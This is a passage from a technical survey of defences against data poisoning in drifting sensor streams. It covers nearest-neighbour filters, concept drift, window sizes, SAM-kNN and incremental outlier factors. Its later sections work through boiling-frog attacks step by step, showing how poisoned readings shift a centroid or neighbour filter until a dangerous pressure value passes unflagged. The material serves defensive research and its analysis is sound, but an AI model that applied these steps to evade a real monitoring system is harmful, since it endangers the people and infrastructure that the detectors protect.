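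Ties in distance need care, especially when sensors report rounded values. If the classifier chose at random among equally distant samples, the neighbours might change for reasons unrelated to the poisons. Jia and colleagues therefore use a fixed ranking, in which poisons don't affect the order of the clean samples.

The defender has only the possibly poisoned dataset, but the argument also works from that dataset back to the clean one. If at most e samples are poisons and its margin is more than 2e, the clean data would have given the same label. That label can still be wrong, and the defender has to assume a value for e.

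A high k allows larger voting margins. Jia and colleagues used k = 5,000, so a unanimous vote could withstand about 2,500 poisons. Lower values of k gave better accuracy without an attack, but guaranteed accuracy fell faster as the number of poisons increased. Rare classes are again at a disadvantage, because a fault with 20 readings can never get more than 20 of the 5,000 votes.

The researchers also studied a classifier that takes a vote among all samples within a fixed radius of the input. With 1,000 poisons in MNIST, its guaranteed accuracy was 22.9% and 40.8% higher than two earlier certified methods, which take votes among many separately trained models. A single poison can corrupt several of those models, but it can corrupt only one vote in a neighbourhood. The radius version also allows a tighter bound for groups of inputs, because an attacker with enough poisons to change any one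 prediction may not have enough to change them all.

Good features help too. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, using CLIP to compute the features raised the guaranteed accuracy of the k-nearest-neighbour classifier by 43.0%. That guarantee assumes nobody has poisoned CLIP, so Jia and colleagues avoided pretrained features in their main tests.

### Why the bound does not certify a filter

A label-vote filter uses the same kind of vote, so part of the guarantee applies to it. If a clean sample's own label leads by more than 2e votes among its clean neighbours, e inserted poisons cannot make the filter remove it. But this does not limit how many poisons the filter keeps, because the attacker can place them where the vote supports their labels.

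The model trained after filtering may also respond to poisons very differently from a nearest-neighbour classifier. In the toy data, the three nearest neighbours of a new recording that measures 1.2 are all honest walks, so with k = 3 the vote of three to zero can withstand one poison anywhere. But a single recording at 9.0 labelled "walking" passes the label-vote filter and moves the averaging classifier's boundary to about 1.7, so that classifier labels the new recording as standing. A poison influences the averaging classifier more the farther away it is, while a distant poison has no influence on the neighbour vote. Jia and colleagues mention filters such as Wilson's and Deep k-NN as related work, but their theorems cover only the predictions of nearest-neighbour classifiers.

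Steinhardt and colleagues calculated approximate upper bounds on the damage that any attack could do to a model trained on filtered data. Their method searches the poisons that would pass the filter for those the model would fit worst, and uses these to calculate the bounds. It assumes that the model's loss (a measure of how badly it fits the data) is about the same on training and test data, and that removing unusual clean samples hardly changes the model.

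This reasoning fails for a distance filter that searches the suspect data, because k + 1 poisons can make any point in feature space permissible. The permitted region is then unbounded, and so is the possible damage to a linear model. If the filter searches only a trusted set, the permitted region is fixed, and the method can in principle handle a fixed region of any shape. However, the published bounds cover only filters based on class averages.

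## When honest sensor data change

A trusted set prevents poisoned readings from counting as one another's neighbours, but it doesn't update when honest data change. Suppose a temperature sensor has supplied eleven trusted readings from a room, running from 20.0 to 21.0 °C in steps of 0.1. A distance filter rejects any new reading whose third-nearest trusted neighbour is more than 0.5 °C away, so it accepts readings from 19.7 to 21.3 °C. Then someone turns up the heating, and the room settles at about 24 °C. The filter rejects all the new readings because they are about 3 °C from the closest trusted one, even though the sensor is working correctly and nobody has attacked it.

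### What counts as concept drift

Losing, Hammer and Wersing, in *KNN Classifier with Self Adjusting Memory for Heterogeneous Concept Drift*, define concept drift as a change in the joint distribution of features and labels. Let Pₜ(x, y) be the probability of features x occurring with label y at time t. Drift has occurred between times t and u if, for some x and y,

Pₜ(x, y) ≠ Pᵤ(x, y).

The joint probability is a product of two parts:

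Pₜ(x, y) = Pₜ(x) · Pₜ(y | x).

The first part describes how common the features are, the second describes how likely the label is for a sample with those features, and either can change.

Suppose the people in a room label sensor readings "comfortable" or "too warm" so that a heating controller can learn from them. If the room warms to 24 °C and they find that too warm, as they always have, only the distribution of the features has changed. Losing and colleagues call this virtual drift. But if a knock makes the sensor read 3.5 °C too high, a reading of 24 °C comes from a room at 20.5 °C, and its correct label is now "comfortable". The relation between features and labels has changed, which is real drift. The readings may be identical in both cases, so a distance filter that ignores labels cannot distinguish the two cases.

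Drift also varies in pace. According to Losing and colleagues, a malfunctioning sensor can cause sudden drift, a slowly degrading one can cause gradual drift, and the seasons can cause recurring drift.

| Cause | Example in the room | Usual pace | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | A knock adds 3.5 °C to every reading | Sudden | Features, and their relation to labels |
| Wear | An ageing part adds 0.01 °C a day | Gradual | Features, and their relation to labels |
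| Season | The room is warmer every summer | Recurring | Features, and perhaps what people find comfortable |
| New device | The replacement sensor hangs nearer the radiator | Sudden | Features, and their relation to labels |
| New user | The next occupant prefers a cooler room | Sudden | Only the relation to labels |

A distance filter that ignores labels would not react to the new occupant, but a label vote would, because the old occupant's labels would outvote the new one's.

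### Whether to store rejected readings

If the filter discards every reading it rejects, it never adapts. A year after the manager turned up the heating, it will still be comparing new readings with the same eleven old ones.

If the filter instead adds every reading to its reference data, including those it rejects, it adapts almost at once.

| New reading | Distance to third neighbour | Decision |
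|---|---|---|
| 24.0 | 3.2 | Reject |
| 24.1 | 3.2 | Reject |
| 23.9 | 2.9 | Reject |
| 24.0 | 0.1 | Accept |

The fourth reading passes because its three nearest neighbours are the three readings before it. The defender can still keep those three out of the training set. But the filter would make the same four decisions if the same values came from a compromised sensor in a room still at 20.5 °C, or from an honest sensor that had fallen behind the radiator. A larger k only delays acceptance. With k = 10 and a matching threshold, the filter would accept the eleventh reading after a step, whether the step was honest or false.

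The defender could also store only the readings that the filter accepts. The outcome then depends on how fast the room warms up. If the temperature rises by 0.1 °C per reading, each new reading is 0.3 °C from its third neighbour, and the filter follows it all the way to 24 °C. If it rises by 0.2 °C per reading, the filter accepts 21.2 and 21.4 but rejects 21.6, whose third neighbour is 0.6 °C away. Each later reading is farther off still, so the filter has lost the room for good. A sensor that reported twice as often would halve the change between readings, and the filter would keep up. (An attacker can imitate a slow rise too.)

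The detector in *MemStream* (Bhatia, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses a small neural network, trained on some normal records, to turn each new record into a set of coordinates. It then scores the record by its distance from its nearest neighbours in a memory of earlier records. If the score is below a threshold, the new record replaces the oldest one in the memory.

Their results show that a threshold can be too strict. On KDDCUP99, a collection of network connection records, the detector reached an AUC of 0.980 at its best threshold. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random anomaly above a random normal record, so guessing gives 0.5.) At a tenth of that threshold, the AUC was 0.938, the same as when the memory never changed. The detector had apparently rejected so many records that it stopped learning from the stream.

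If the threshold is too loose, an anomaly can get into the memory and make similar anomalies look normal. Bhatia and colleagues put one known anomaly into the memory at the start of a test on NSL-KDD, a cleaned-up version of KDDCUP99. With the threshold that had been best on KDDCUP99, the AUC was only 0.771 when the score used the single nearest neighbour, and 0.888 when it averaged the distances to the nearest three. A threshold suited to NSL-KDD raised these to 0.933 and 0.965. The best threshold therefore differed between two closely related datasets. The researchers found it by trying several values on each, which a defender without labelled anomalies could not do.

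### How long the window should be

Most streaming systems eventually discard old samples, and the length of the window determines how soon. A short window drops outdated samples quickly but holds fewer examples of anything unusual. Losing and colleagues measured the effect with a nearest-neighbour classifier that used k = 5 and a fixed-length window.

| Data | How they change | Error with 1,000 samples | Error with 5,000 samples |
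|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial clusters that swap places | Suddenly, every 3,000 samples | 10.2% | 45.9% |
| Artificial clusters in constant motion | Gradually | 12.9% | 20.4% |
| Chessboard, shown alternately in parts and whole | Recurring | 13.7% | 7.4% |
| Webcam images of ten buildings in Venice | With light and weather over 20 days | 20.7% | 22.7% |

The longer window did very badly on the clusters that swapped places. Since they swapped every 3,000 samples, a window of 5,000 always contained samples from an earlier arrangement, and the labels on those samples were now wrong. On the chessboard, old samples stayed correct and became useful again when their squares returned, so the longer window nearly halved the error.

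Bhatia and colleagues derived two rules for the length of a window. For data that repeat, the window should hold at least one full cycle. If the room is 20 °C at night and 24 °C in the afternoon, and the sensor reports once a minute, that means 1,440 readings. With a window of six hours, the filter would forget each afternoon before the next one came and reject the first three warm readings every day. For data that drift steadily, the window should be shorter than about

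2σ√m / α,

where σ is the standard deviation of each measurement, m the number of measurements in a record and α the distance the average moves per record. Beyond that length, the window contains records from a distribution that no longer overlaps much with the current one, which can hide real anomalies. The probability guarantee in their proof is only useful when each record has dozens of measurements, so for a single temperature the formula is a rule of thumb.

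The two rules can conflict. The eleven reference readings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 °C. If the sensor's calibration drifts by 0.001 °C per reading, or about 1.4 °C a day, the window should hold fewer than about 630 readings, which is less than half of what the daily cycle requires. A yearly cycle would require more than 500,000 readings, and even very slow wear could make the oldest ones misleading.

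Experiments haven't settled how large the memory should be. On KDDCUP99, Bhatia and colleagues got their best result with 256 records in memory, and the AUC fell to 0.811 with 1,024. They conclude that a very large memory does harm because it retains earlier trends. But on NSL-KDD the AUC kept rising, from 0.923 with 256 records to 0.991 with 16,384, the largest memory they tried.

The number of samples is also a poor measure of time if a device reports irregularly. *Adaptive Temporal Windowing for Streaming Outlier Detection* proposes updating the model after a set time instead of a set number of samples, because readings often arrive in bursts. For example, if the temperature sensor lost its connection overnight and sent 600 stored readings at once in the morning, a window of 600 readings would contain only that night's data.

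### Neighbours from the same sensor

A room's temperature cannot change much in a second, so if a sensor reports every second, successive readings are nearly identical. A reading's nearest neighbours in a recent window are then often the few readings that came just before it from the same device.

This weakens the third premise, that most of a sample's neighbours are clean. An attacker normally has to place poisons carefully to surround one with others, but a compromised sensor does this just by repeating the same false value. With k = 3 and every reading stored, the filter accepts the sensor's fourth false reading, four seconds after the attack began. A sensor stuck at 24.0 °C produces the same result without an attacker.

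Near-copies also make a window less informative than its size suggests. If successive readings have a correlation of r, and the correlation keeps shrinking by that factor with each further step, the average of n readings is about as reliable as the average of

n(1 − r) / (1 + r)

independent ones. With r = 0.99, a window of 1,000 readings is worth about five. A threshold at the 99th percentile of such a window may look precise, but it depends on the conditions at a handful of moments.

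Labels have the same problem. Activity recognition systems often split a recording into short, overlapping segments and treat each as a sample. If a volunteer sits down but forgets to stop recording "walking", dozens of similar segments get the same false label, so each one's label matches its neighbours'. The earlier calculation, in which the majority of nine neighbours was hardly ever wrong, does not apply here because it assumed independent errors.

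A defender with several sensors can require a reading's neighbours to come from different devices. A compromised sensor could then no longer supply its own neighbours, and with k = 3 an attacker would need four sensors reporting the false value. But the rule would also reject readings from an honest sensor beside a sunny window, because no other sensor shares its conditions. A defender with a single sensor could instead count at most one neighbour from each hour. The filter would then take about three hours to accept a false step change, instead of four seconds, and an honest change would be delayed by just as much.

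### Late labels and relabelled patterns

Stream classifiers usually rely on receiving true labels promptly. In Losing and colleagues' experiments, each label arrived immediately after the prediction. In practice, a technician may confirm a fault only at the next inspection. If labels come two weeks late and a sensor reports once a minute, the most recent 20,160 readings have no confirmed label. A window of the last 5,000 readings covers three and a half days, so it would contain no labelled samples, and a vote would have to use samples at least two weeks old. A distance filter that ignores labels avoids this delay.

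Even when labels arrive promptly, a nearest-neighbour vote can erase a new pattern. Suppose the reference data include five readings from last winter, between 23.8 and 24.2 °C, which the occupant labelled "too warm". In summer, the occupant wears lighter clothes and starts to label 24.0 °C "comfortable". With k = 5, all five neighbours are the winter readings, so a relabelling filter changes the new label to "too warm".

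The next result depends on whether the system stores the occupant's labels or the changed ones. If it stores the occupant's labels, the fourth summer reading has three "comfortable" neighbours and two "too warm" ones, so it keeps its label. If it stores the changed labels, every summer reading adds another vote for "too warm". The filter then never accepts the new pattern, and a model trained on the summer data learns the occupant's preferences from last winter.

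The k-NN defender in niteshade, a Python library with tools for defending against poisoning, implements Paudice and colleagues' relabelling filter for data that arrive in batches. A user creates it with initial samples and labels, a number of neighbours and a threshold, and it applies the neighbours' vote to each incoming sample. The class documentation describes no step that adds new samples to the initial set or removes old ones. A user who expects drift should therefore check how the code treats the initial data, and may have to create a new defender from newer samples.

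### Incremental local outlier factors

The local outlier factor compares a sample's density with that of its neighbours, so a new sample can change the factors of old ones. Recalculating every factor after each new sample would be slow. Pokrajac, Lazarevic and Latecki avoided this in *Incremental Local Outlier Detection for Data Streams* (2007) by updating only the factors that a new sample affects. Hu, Chen and Wang describe the four main steps of this update in *An Efficient Outlier Detection Algorithm for Data Streaming* (2025).

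1. Find the new sample's k nearest neighbours.
2. Find the existing samples that now have the new one among their own k nearest neighbours, and correct their distances to the k-th neighbour.
3. Recalculate the density of each sample whose reachability distances have changed as a result.
4. Recalculate the outlier factors that depend on those densities, and calculate the new sample's own factor.

Pokrajac and colleagues showed that adding or deleting a sample affects only a limited number of others, however large the dataset is. Updating only those samples gives the same factors as rerunning the original method from the beginning.

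In the room, with k = 3, the first reading of 24.0 °C has a factor of more than 13 because the eleven older readings are much closer together. Once 24.1, 23.9 and another 24.0 have arrived, each of the four new readings has the other three as its nearest neighbours. The fourth reading gets a factor of about 1.2, and the first reading's factor drops to about the same value. The method therefore adapts as quickly as the simple distance filter that stores everything, and it also clears the readings it had flagged. This is correct if the room really is warmer, but not if the sensor is just behind the radiator.

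The incremental method does not check whether old samples are still relevant. If the defender never deletes any, a reading from five years ago counts as much as one from this morning, and the memory needed grows without limit. Hu and colleagues add that a stream with a very different pattern can alter the factors of the original samples and make the chosen k unsuitable. In their simulations with a fixed k, detection became less accurate once the number of new samples passed a certain point.

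Hu and colleagues' own version calculates a factor for each new sample and leaves earlier factors unchanged. It needs less computation, and its accuracy declined more slowly in the simulations. In the room, the first reading of 24.0 °C would keep its factor of more than 13 even after hundreds of similar readings. They regard this as an advantage when a sample was definitely an outlier. After an honest change, though, the defender would have to clear the early readings by some other means.

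### Removing old samples that contradict new ones

Losing and colleagues designed the SAM-kNN classifier for drifting data streams. Its short-term memory is a window of the most recent samples, and its long-term memory holds older samples that do not contradict the recent ones.

After each new sample, SAM-kNN compares several windows of its short-term memory: the full memory, the most recent half, the most recent quarter and so on, down to a minimum of 50 samples. In each window, it predicts each sample in order from those before it and counts the errors. The window with the lowest error rate becomes the new short-term memory. After a sudden change, this is usually a shorter window because it contains fewer outdated samples.

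The system removes discarded samples that contradict recent data before moving the rest into the long-term memory. It checks the long-term memory again whenever a new sample arrives. For a new sample with label y, this check has two steps.

1. Among the sample's k nearest neighbours in the short-term memory, find the farthest one that also has label y. Its distance sets a radius.
2. Among the sample's k nearest neighbours in the long-term memory, delete those that lie within the radius and have a different label.

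For example, with k = 3, suppose a new reading of 24.1 °C is labelled "comfortable". Its three nearest recent readings are 24.2, 24.0 and 23.9 °C, all with the same label, so the radius is 0.2 °C. The long-term memory contains winter readings of 23.8, 24.0, 24.2 and 26.0 °C labelled "too warm". The system deletes 24.0 and 24.2 but keeps 23.8 and 26.0, which lie outside the radius, since the new reading is no evidence about a room at 26 °C. When the memory is full, the system replaces the samples of each class with half as many cluster centres.

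For each prediction, SAM-kNN uses its short-term memory, its long-term memory or both together, whichever has recently been most accurate. Over 13 datasets and with room for 5,000 samples, it had an average error of 12.4%, compared with 24.0% for a fixed window of the same size. The difference was largest on an artificial dataset of moving squares, where old samples could become misleading after 120 new ones. SAM-kNN had an error of 2.3% on that dataset, and the fixed window 68.9%. SAM-kNN still made mistakes for a while after sudden changes, and for longer when the change was smaller or the window contained many samples from before it.

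These are strong results for honest drift, but they depend on recent labels being correct. When an old label and a new one conflict, a poison filter with old reference data treats the new label as suspect, while SAM-kNN treats the old one as out of date. A single wrong label does little damage, because without a recent neighbour that shares the label, SAM-kNN has no radius to delete within, so it deletes nothing. But two wrong labels close together can remove correct samples from the long-term memory. None of the 13 datasets contained deliberate poisons.

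### Computing and memory on a small device

Whether a sensor can run such a filter itself depends mostly on how often it reports. A wristband that measures acceleration and rotation on three axes 50 times a second would make 1.5 million comparisons a second if it compared every reading with those from the last ten minutes.

- The window holds 50 × 600 = 30,000 readings.
- Each second, the filter calculates 50 × 30,000 = 1.5 million distances. At about 18 arithmetic operations per distance, that is 27 million operations.
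- With six values per reading and four bytes per value, the window takes up 720 kilobytes.

A microcontroller for a wearable device might have 256 kilobytes of memory and run at 64 million cycles a second. The window wouldn't fit, and the arithmetic alone would take up much of the processor's time and drain the battery.

Summarising each second as one sample with six values makes the task easy, but removes any detail shorter than a second. The window then holds 600 samples in about 14 kilobytes, and the filter calculates 600 distances a second instead of 1.5 million. A full-day window would still need about two megabytes, so memory can run out well before processing capacity does.

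Approximate search reduces the number of distances the system has to compute. The system might sort the 30,000 readings into 173 groups of about 173 each, compare a new reading with the centre of each group and then search only the three closest groups. That takes about 690 distances instead of 30,000. The search may miss a true neighbour that lies just inside another group, but this can only increase the distance it finds to the k-th neighbour. A plain distance filter may therefore remove more clean readings, but it won't accept a poisoned reading that an exact search would have rejected. A label vote or a local outlier factor could change in either direction. Approximate search also doesn't save memory, and the groups need updating as the data drift.

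Some methods need much more computation than a single search. To calculate the error of a 5,000-sample window from scratch, SAM-kNN must compare each sample with every earlier one, which takes about 12.5 million distance calculations. Losing and colleagues note that the system can usually update the previous result instead, because the window often grows by only one sample. As published, Hu and colleagues' algorithm keeps a table with a row and a column for every sample. With 10,000 samples, that is 100 million entries, or 400 megabytes at four bytes each, although the densities depend on only k entries per row.

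The temperature sensor is a much easier case. If it reports once a minute, a year of readings takes about two megabytes. Because each reading is a single number, the system can keep them sorted and find the right place for a new one in about 20 comparisons.

Kumar and Jerlin (2026), in *Intelligent defense at the edge*, a survey of intrusion detection for connected devices, write that conventional security methods often don't suit such devices because their processing power, memory and energy are limited. But the studies they reviewed typically used computers such as the Raspberry Pi or workstations with graphics processors, and all of these windows are small for such machines. A wristband that sends its data to a phone or a local gateway can leave the search to that device, though this increases radio traffic.

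### Direct evidence on sensor streams

Controlled tests of nearest-neighbour poison filters on drifting sensor data are hard to find. Mithsara and colleagues write that existing defences for wearable devices work less well when the data distribution changes, and that methods that do well on one device may fail on another. The defences they review include Paudice and colleagues' label vote. Their criticism is plausible, given how the filter treats the warmer room, but they make it while reviewing earlier work and give no measurement of how much protection is lost or how soon.

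The available experiments each cover part of the question. Paudice and colleagues, Peri and colleagues, and others tested filters against poisons in fixed datasets. Losing and colleagues used changing data that nobody had poisoned. Bhatia and colleagues also used changing data, but their only test of a corrupted memory involved one anomaly in network records. None of these experiments shows how many honest readings a poison filter would discard in the months after a sensor's calibration slips, or how many poisons would get through if the defender relaxed the threshold to keep those readings.

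Research on industrial sensors has similar gaps. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri (2026) reviewed 50 studies of attacks and defences, covering seven attack types, including poisoning. They found that researchers tested defences under simplified assumptions about the attacker, and that datasets and attack models differed too much for easy comparison. They also describe a clear gap between realistic industrial benchmarks and the synthetic data used in controlled experiments. Two of their three examples of realistic benchmarks come from water systems, but the third, NSL-KDD, consists of network connections and has no physical sensor readings.

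In their review, Alsaidlani and colleagues argue that in a realistic attack, manipulated data for anomaly detection should remain consistent over time, and altered readings for fault diagnosis should stay within a physically plausible range. An experiment that scatters unrelated false values through the temperature record would fail the first criterion. The distance filter would easily find each false value because it would be isolated among readings of 20 or 21 °C. A compromised sensor is more likely to produce a long run of similar values, which are harder to filter out because they soon become one another's neighbours.

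The way researchers split their data can also make a filter look better than it is. If they randomly assign readings from one long recording to the reference data and the test data, almost every test reading has a near-copy in the reference data, recorded a second earlier or later. The filter then seems to remove hardly any clean readings. A fairer test would take the reference data from the first weeks and run the filter on the following months in order, or on people and devices absent from the reference data.

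## When an attacker gradually shifts the reference data

A filter that adapts to genuine changes in the data has to learn from the readings it accepts, and some of those may come from an attacker. Suppose a detector monitors the pressure in a pipe. Its 1,000 stored readings average 5 bar, and it accepts any new reading within 1 bar of that average. An attacker who controls the sensor's output wants a dangerous reading of 9 bar to pass without an alarm. The detector would reject 9 bar today, but the attacker can gradually raise the average by sending slightly high readings that the detector accepts, until 9 bar is within range.

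1. The attacker sends 6.000 bar, the highest reading the detector accepts.
2. The detector learns from this reading, and its average rises from 5.000 to 5.001.
3. The detector now accepts readings up to 6.001, so the attacker sends 6.001.
4. The average rises to 5.002, and the limit rises with it.

After 3,000 false readings, the average is 8 bar and the detector accepts 9. At one reading a minute, the attack takes 50 hours, and every false reading is within the limits when it arrives. Researchers call this a boiling-frog attack, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice its water slowly heating up.

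### How fast the average can move

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how many poisoned samples such an attack needs. Their detector accepts a sample if it lies within a fixed radius r of the centroid c, the average of the n stored samples. It starts from clean data and learns only from samples it accepts. The attacker knows the detector and its data, and can add samples but not change existing ones. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that the radius stays fixed because operators usually set it by hand after checking alarms, and because a radius learned from the data would give the attacker something else to poison.

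When the memory is full, each accepted sample x replaces an old sample z, and the average becomes

c′ = c + (x − z)/n.

Kloft and Laskov compare four rules for choosing z:

- **Oldest-out** discards the sample that has been in memory longest.
- **Random-out** discards a random sample.
- **Nearest-out** discards the stored sample closest to the new one, which should keep the remaining samples varied.
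- **Average-out** uses the current average as z, so the detector needs to remember only the average. The pressure example uses this rule.

They measure the attacker's progress by the relative displacement

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r,

where c₀ is the original average, cᵢ is the average after i poisons, and a is an arrow of length 1 pointing from c₀ towards the sample the attacker wants to get accepted. D is therefore the distance the average has moved in that direction, counted in radii. The target of 9 bar is four radii from the original average, so the detector accepts it once D reaches 3.

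The best poison for the attacker always lies at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target. If the detector never discards anything, each new sample counts for less than the one before, and

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n), so i ≥ n(eᴰ − 1).

The number of poisons needed then grows exponentially with the displacement, as Nelson and Joseph found in 2006. With a fixed window and the average-out rule, each poison moves the average by the same amount, so D = i/n. Random-out gives the same result on average. The table shows how many poisons the attacker needs if the detector starts with 1,000 samples.

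| Displacement D | Unlimited memory | Window of 1,000, average-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | about 197 | 180 |
| 1 | about 1,720 | 1,000 |
| 3 | about 19,100 | 3,000 |
| 5 | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | about 22 million | 10,000 |

Unlimited memory protects well against distant targets but hardly at all against close ones. It also makes the detector adapt more and more slowly to legitimate changes in the data, which defeats the purpose of updating it.

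Oldest-out is easier to attack than average-out, although Kloft and Laskov treat the two as essentially equivalent. Suppose false readings have already raised the average to 6 bar. The next one, at 7 bar, pushes out an original reading of about 5 bar, so the average rises by 0.002 bar instead of the 0.001 bar under average-out. The detector accepts 9 bar after about 1,670 false readings instead of 3,000. In a long attack, the average moves about two radii for every 1,000 false readings, twice as fast as under average-out.

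Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on nearest-out with 100 stored samples, 500 poisons and between 2 and 100 measurements per sample. The displacement grew in proportion to the number of poisons, even though a poison at the edge tends to replace a stored sample already near the edge, which would seem to make nearest-out safer. With few measurements per sample, the attack was about as slow as against unlimited memory, but with many it was faster than against average-out.

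A poison can move the average further when each sample has more measurements, because samples are then further apart and even the nearest neighbour that the poison replaces is far from it. Kloft and Laskov roughly estimate that, with n stored samples and d measurements per sample, a poison moves the average n^(−1/d) times as far as it would under average-out. For 100 stored samples, that is 10% as far with two measurements, 75% with 16 and 95% with 100.

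Nearest-out also has a drawback when honest data change. If the accepted region moves away from an old sample, accepted readings may never be close enough to replace it, so the outdated sample stays in memory.

### Limiting the attacker's share and the false alarms

So far, the attacker has supplied every new sample. If honest samples arrive as well, they pull the average back. Let ν be the attacker's share of the new samples. When the average has moved by D radii, a poison pushes it forward by 1/n of a radius, and an honest sample pulls it back by D/n on average. The two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so the expected displacement under average-out never exceeds

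ν / (1 − ν),

however long the attack lasts. A share of 5% gives a limit of about 0.05 radii, 20% gives 0.25, and 50% gives 1. To reach a displacement of 3 in the pressure example, the attacker would need 75% of the readings.

This calculation assumes that the detector learns from every honest sample. In practice, a detector whose average has moved would start to reject some of them, and rejected samples cannot pull the average back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a safeguard. If the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the defender restores a safe earlier state and temporarily switches off updating. The expected displacement is then at most

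(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)).

With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this comes to 0.058, compared with 0.053 without the correction. Both limits assume that the average of the honest samples stays constant, so they don't cover an attack that takes place while the honest data are also drifting.

For sensors, the attacker's share depends on how the defender organises the reference data. If ten sensors share one set and report equally often, an attacker who controls one of them has a 10% share and can cause a displacement of at most 0.11. But if each sensor has its own reference data, the compromised sensor supplies all the new readings in its set, and the displacement has no limit.

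### The experiments with web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on 2,950 web requests to a research institute and 69 attacks of 20 kinds. They gave the attacks the attributes of ordinary requests, so that only the malicious content stood out. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. This gives nearly 17 million possible coordinates, but about 250 directions accounted for 99% of the variation.

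In the first test, the attacker controlled all new data, and the detector stored 250 requests under the nearest-out rule. The attacks needed at most about 88 poisons, or 35% of the number of stored requests. The average moved about half as fast as the theory predicts for average-out. Kloft and Laskov attribute the slower movement to the approximations needed to turn the ideal poisons into real requests.

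They then calculated the share of traffic an attacker would need to control for each kind of attack against a detector with 1,000 training requests. The malicious requests were only 0.058 to 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so the required shares ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. At such short distances, unlimited memory would barely help the defender. Even for the farthest target, an attacker who controlled all the traffic would need about 196 poisons instead of 179.

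In a simulation of the attack with the farthest target, the attacker succeeded when supplying 16% of the traffic and failed at 14%, which agrees well with the theory's predicted threshold of 15.2%. Generating 15% of a busy website's traffic might be expensive, but someone who has taken over a single sensor doesn't have that expense.

The false-alarm safeguard is harder to apply to small amounts of data. Kloft and Laskov set a limit of 0.5%, five times the detector's intended false-alarm rate, and measured the rate on 500 separate honest requests, so three false alarms would exceed the limit. They suggest holding back new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate. A sensor that reports once a minute produces 1,440 readings in that time, which puts the limit at about seven false alarms. Successive readings are so similar that one brief disturbance could cause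 all seven.

### What carries over to nearest neighbours

These theorems are about centroids. The same general feedback occurs in any filter that learns from the data it accepts, but the numerical results do not carry over, and a nearest-neighbour filter can be much easier to manipulate.

Suppose a distance filter for the same pipe accepts a reading if its fifth-nearest stored neighbour is no more than 0.5 bar away. It starts with 1,000 honest readings between 4 and 6 bar, including at least five at 6.0. An attacker can add five false readings at 6.5 bar because the readings at 6.0 are close enough. Those allow five more at 7.0, and the attacker continues in steps of 0.5 bar up to 8.5. After these 25 false readings, the filter accepts 9 bar. Against the centroid detector under average-out, the attacker needed 3,000 false readings.

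In general, moving the limit by a distance L takes roughly kL/T poisons, where k is the number of neighbours the filter checks (five here) and T is its threshold. Storing more samples, even with unlimited memory, would not slow the attack, because a poison needs only five nearby neighbours to pass the filter, however many other samples are far away.

Limiting the attacker's share of the data also helps less. Honest readings only add neighbours near 5 bar, so they cannot undo the shift in what a neighbour filter accepts. The attacker only needs enough recent poisons in the window at the same time. With a window of 1,000 readings, one poison in every 100 would be enough, and adding the 25 poisons would take less than two days at one reading a minute.

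The false-alarm safeguard would not detect this attack either. A centroid detector's accepted region moves, so the detector starts rejecting some honest readings and the false-alarm rate rises. The neighbour filter's region grows instead, and honest readings at 5 bar still have plenty of neighbours, so the false-alarm rate stays the same. Checking how far the accepted region now extends beyond the original data would reveal the change, but honest drift would also trigger this check.

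An attacker can shift a label vote in a similar way. Suppose a machine's stored vibration readings are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with the label "normal" and 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 with the label "fault". The filter uses k = 3 and stores every sample that passes. Samples at 5.4, 5.6, 5.8 and 6.1, all with the false label "normal", each pass in turn by two votes to one. A correctly labelled fault reading at 6.0 then has one "fault" neighbour and two "normal" neighbours, so the filter discards it. The attack adds false samples and makes the filter reject correctly labelled ones that could have counteracted them.

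These examples are calculations, not experiments. *Adversarial Anomaly Detection* comes closer to a direct test. It estimates the smallest number of harmless-looking poisons that would make a detector accept a later attack, then compares these estimates with the number needed for real anomalies in standard test datasets. The detectors include the local outlier factor and DBSCAN, which groups samples connected through dense surroundings. A chain of poisons between a dense group and an anomaly could defeat DBSCAN much as the chain of pressure readings defeats the distance filter.

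### Tests on network traffic and industrial signals

*Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studies poisoning of a detector that learns the main patterns in a network's traffic and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. The detector works much like the low-rank filter. The attacker wants to hide a later attack that floods part of the network.

In the group's earlier experiments, an attacker could do this with little extra traffic. The experiments used five-minute averages from 54 links, or 2,016 measurements per link each week. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of flooding attacks. If the attacker first added an average of 4% more traffic to the links along the intended route, the detector missed about 8%. With 10% more, it missed 24%. An attacker who raised the volume gradually, by 5% from one week to the next, had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks.

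*Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found industrial signals harder to poison. It tested a detector built on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal signals. The detector keeps learning while in use and raises an alarm if its reproduction differs too much from the real signal. The successful attacks used a series of poisoned signals that changed in small steps from the normal signal to the one the attacker wanted to hide.

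This worked only for small attacks. When the attack signal differed more from the normal one, every attempt set off an alarm on either a poison sample or a clean validation sample. The clean sample serves the same purpose as Kloft and Laskov's false-alarm check, since it shows when the detector has stopped recognising normal data. The attack's position also mattered, as neither poisoning algorithm could hide a significant attack at the top of an artificial wave. The result is encouraging for autoencoders, but a neighbour filter can learn to accept an attack signal without forgetting the normal one, so a clean validation sample might not reveal the poisoning.

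Tests on fixed data cannot show this feedback, even when the data come from connected devices. Zahoor, Abbasi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust IoT security using isolation forest and one class SVM algorithms*, studied label flipping using 288,929 normal and 161,043 attack records. Their two detectors learned only from training records labelled "normal", so a flipped label could let an attack record into the training data. But the training set was complete before testing began, so no accepted record could help the next one get accepted.

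### Filters the attacker cannot shift

A defender can stop an attacker from shifting the reference data by building the filter from clean data and never updating it. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) tests how well such a filter protects a classifier that still learns from every sample the filter accepts. The attacker in these tests knew exactly how the filter worked but could not change it.

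Wang and colleagues compared the centroid and slab filters with a simple limit on the size of a sample's measurements. They used a logistic regression classifier that adjusts its weights slightly after each sample, in a direction that depends on the sample's features and label.

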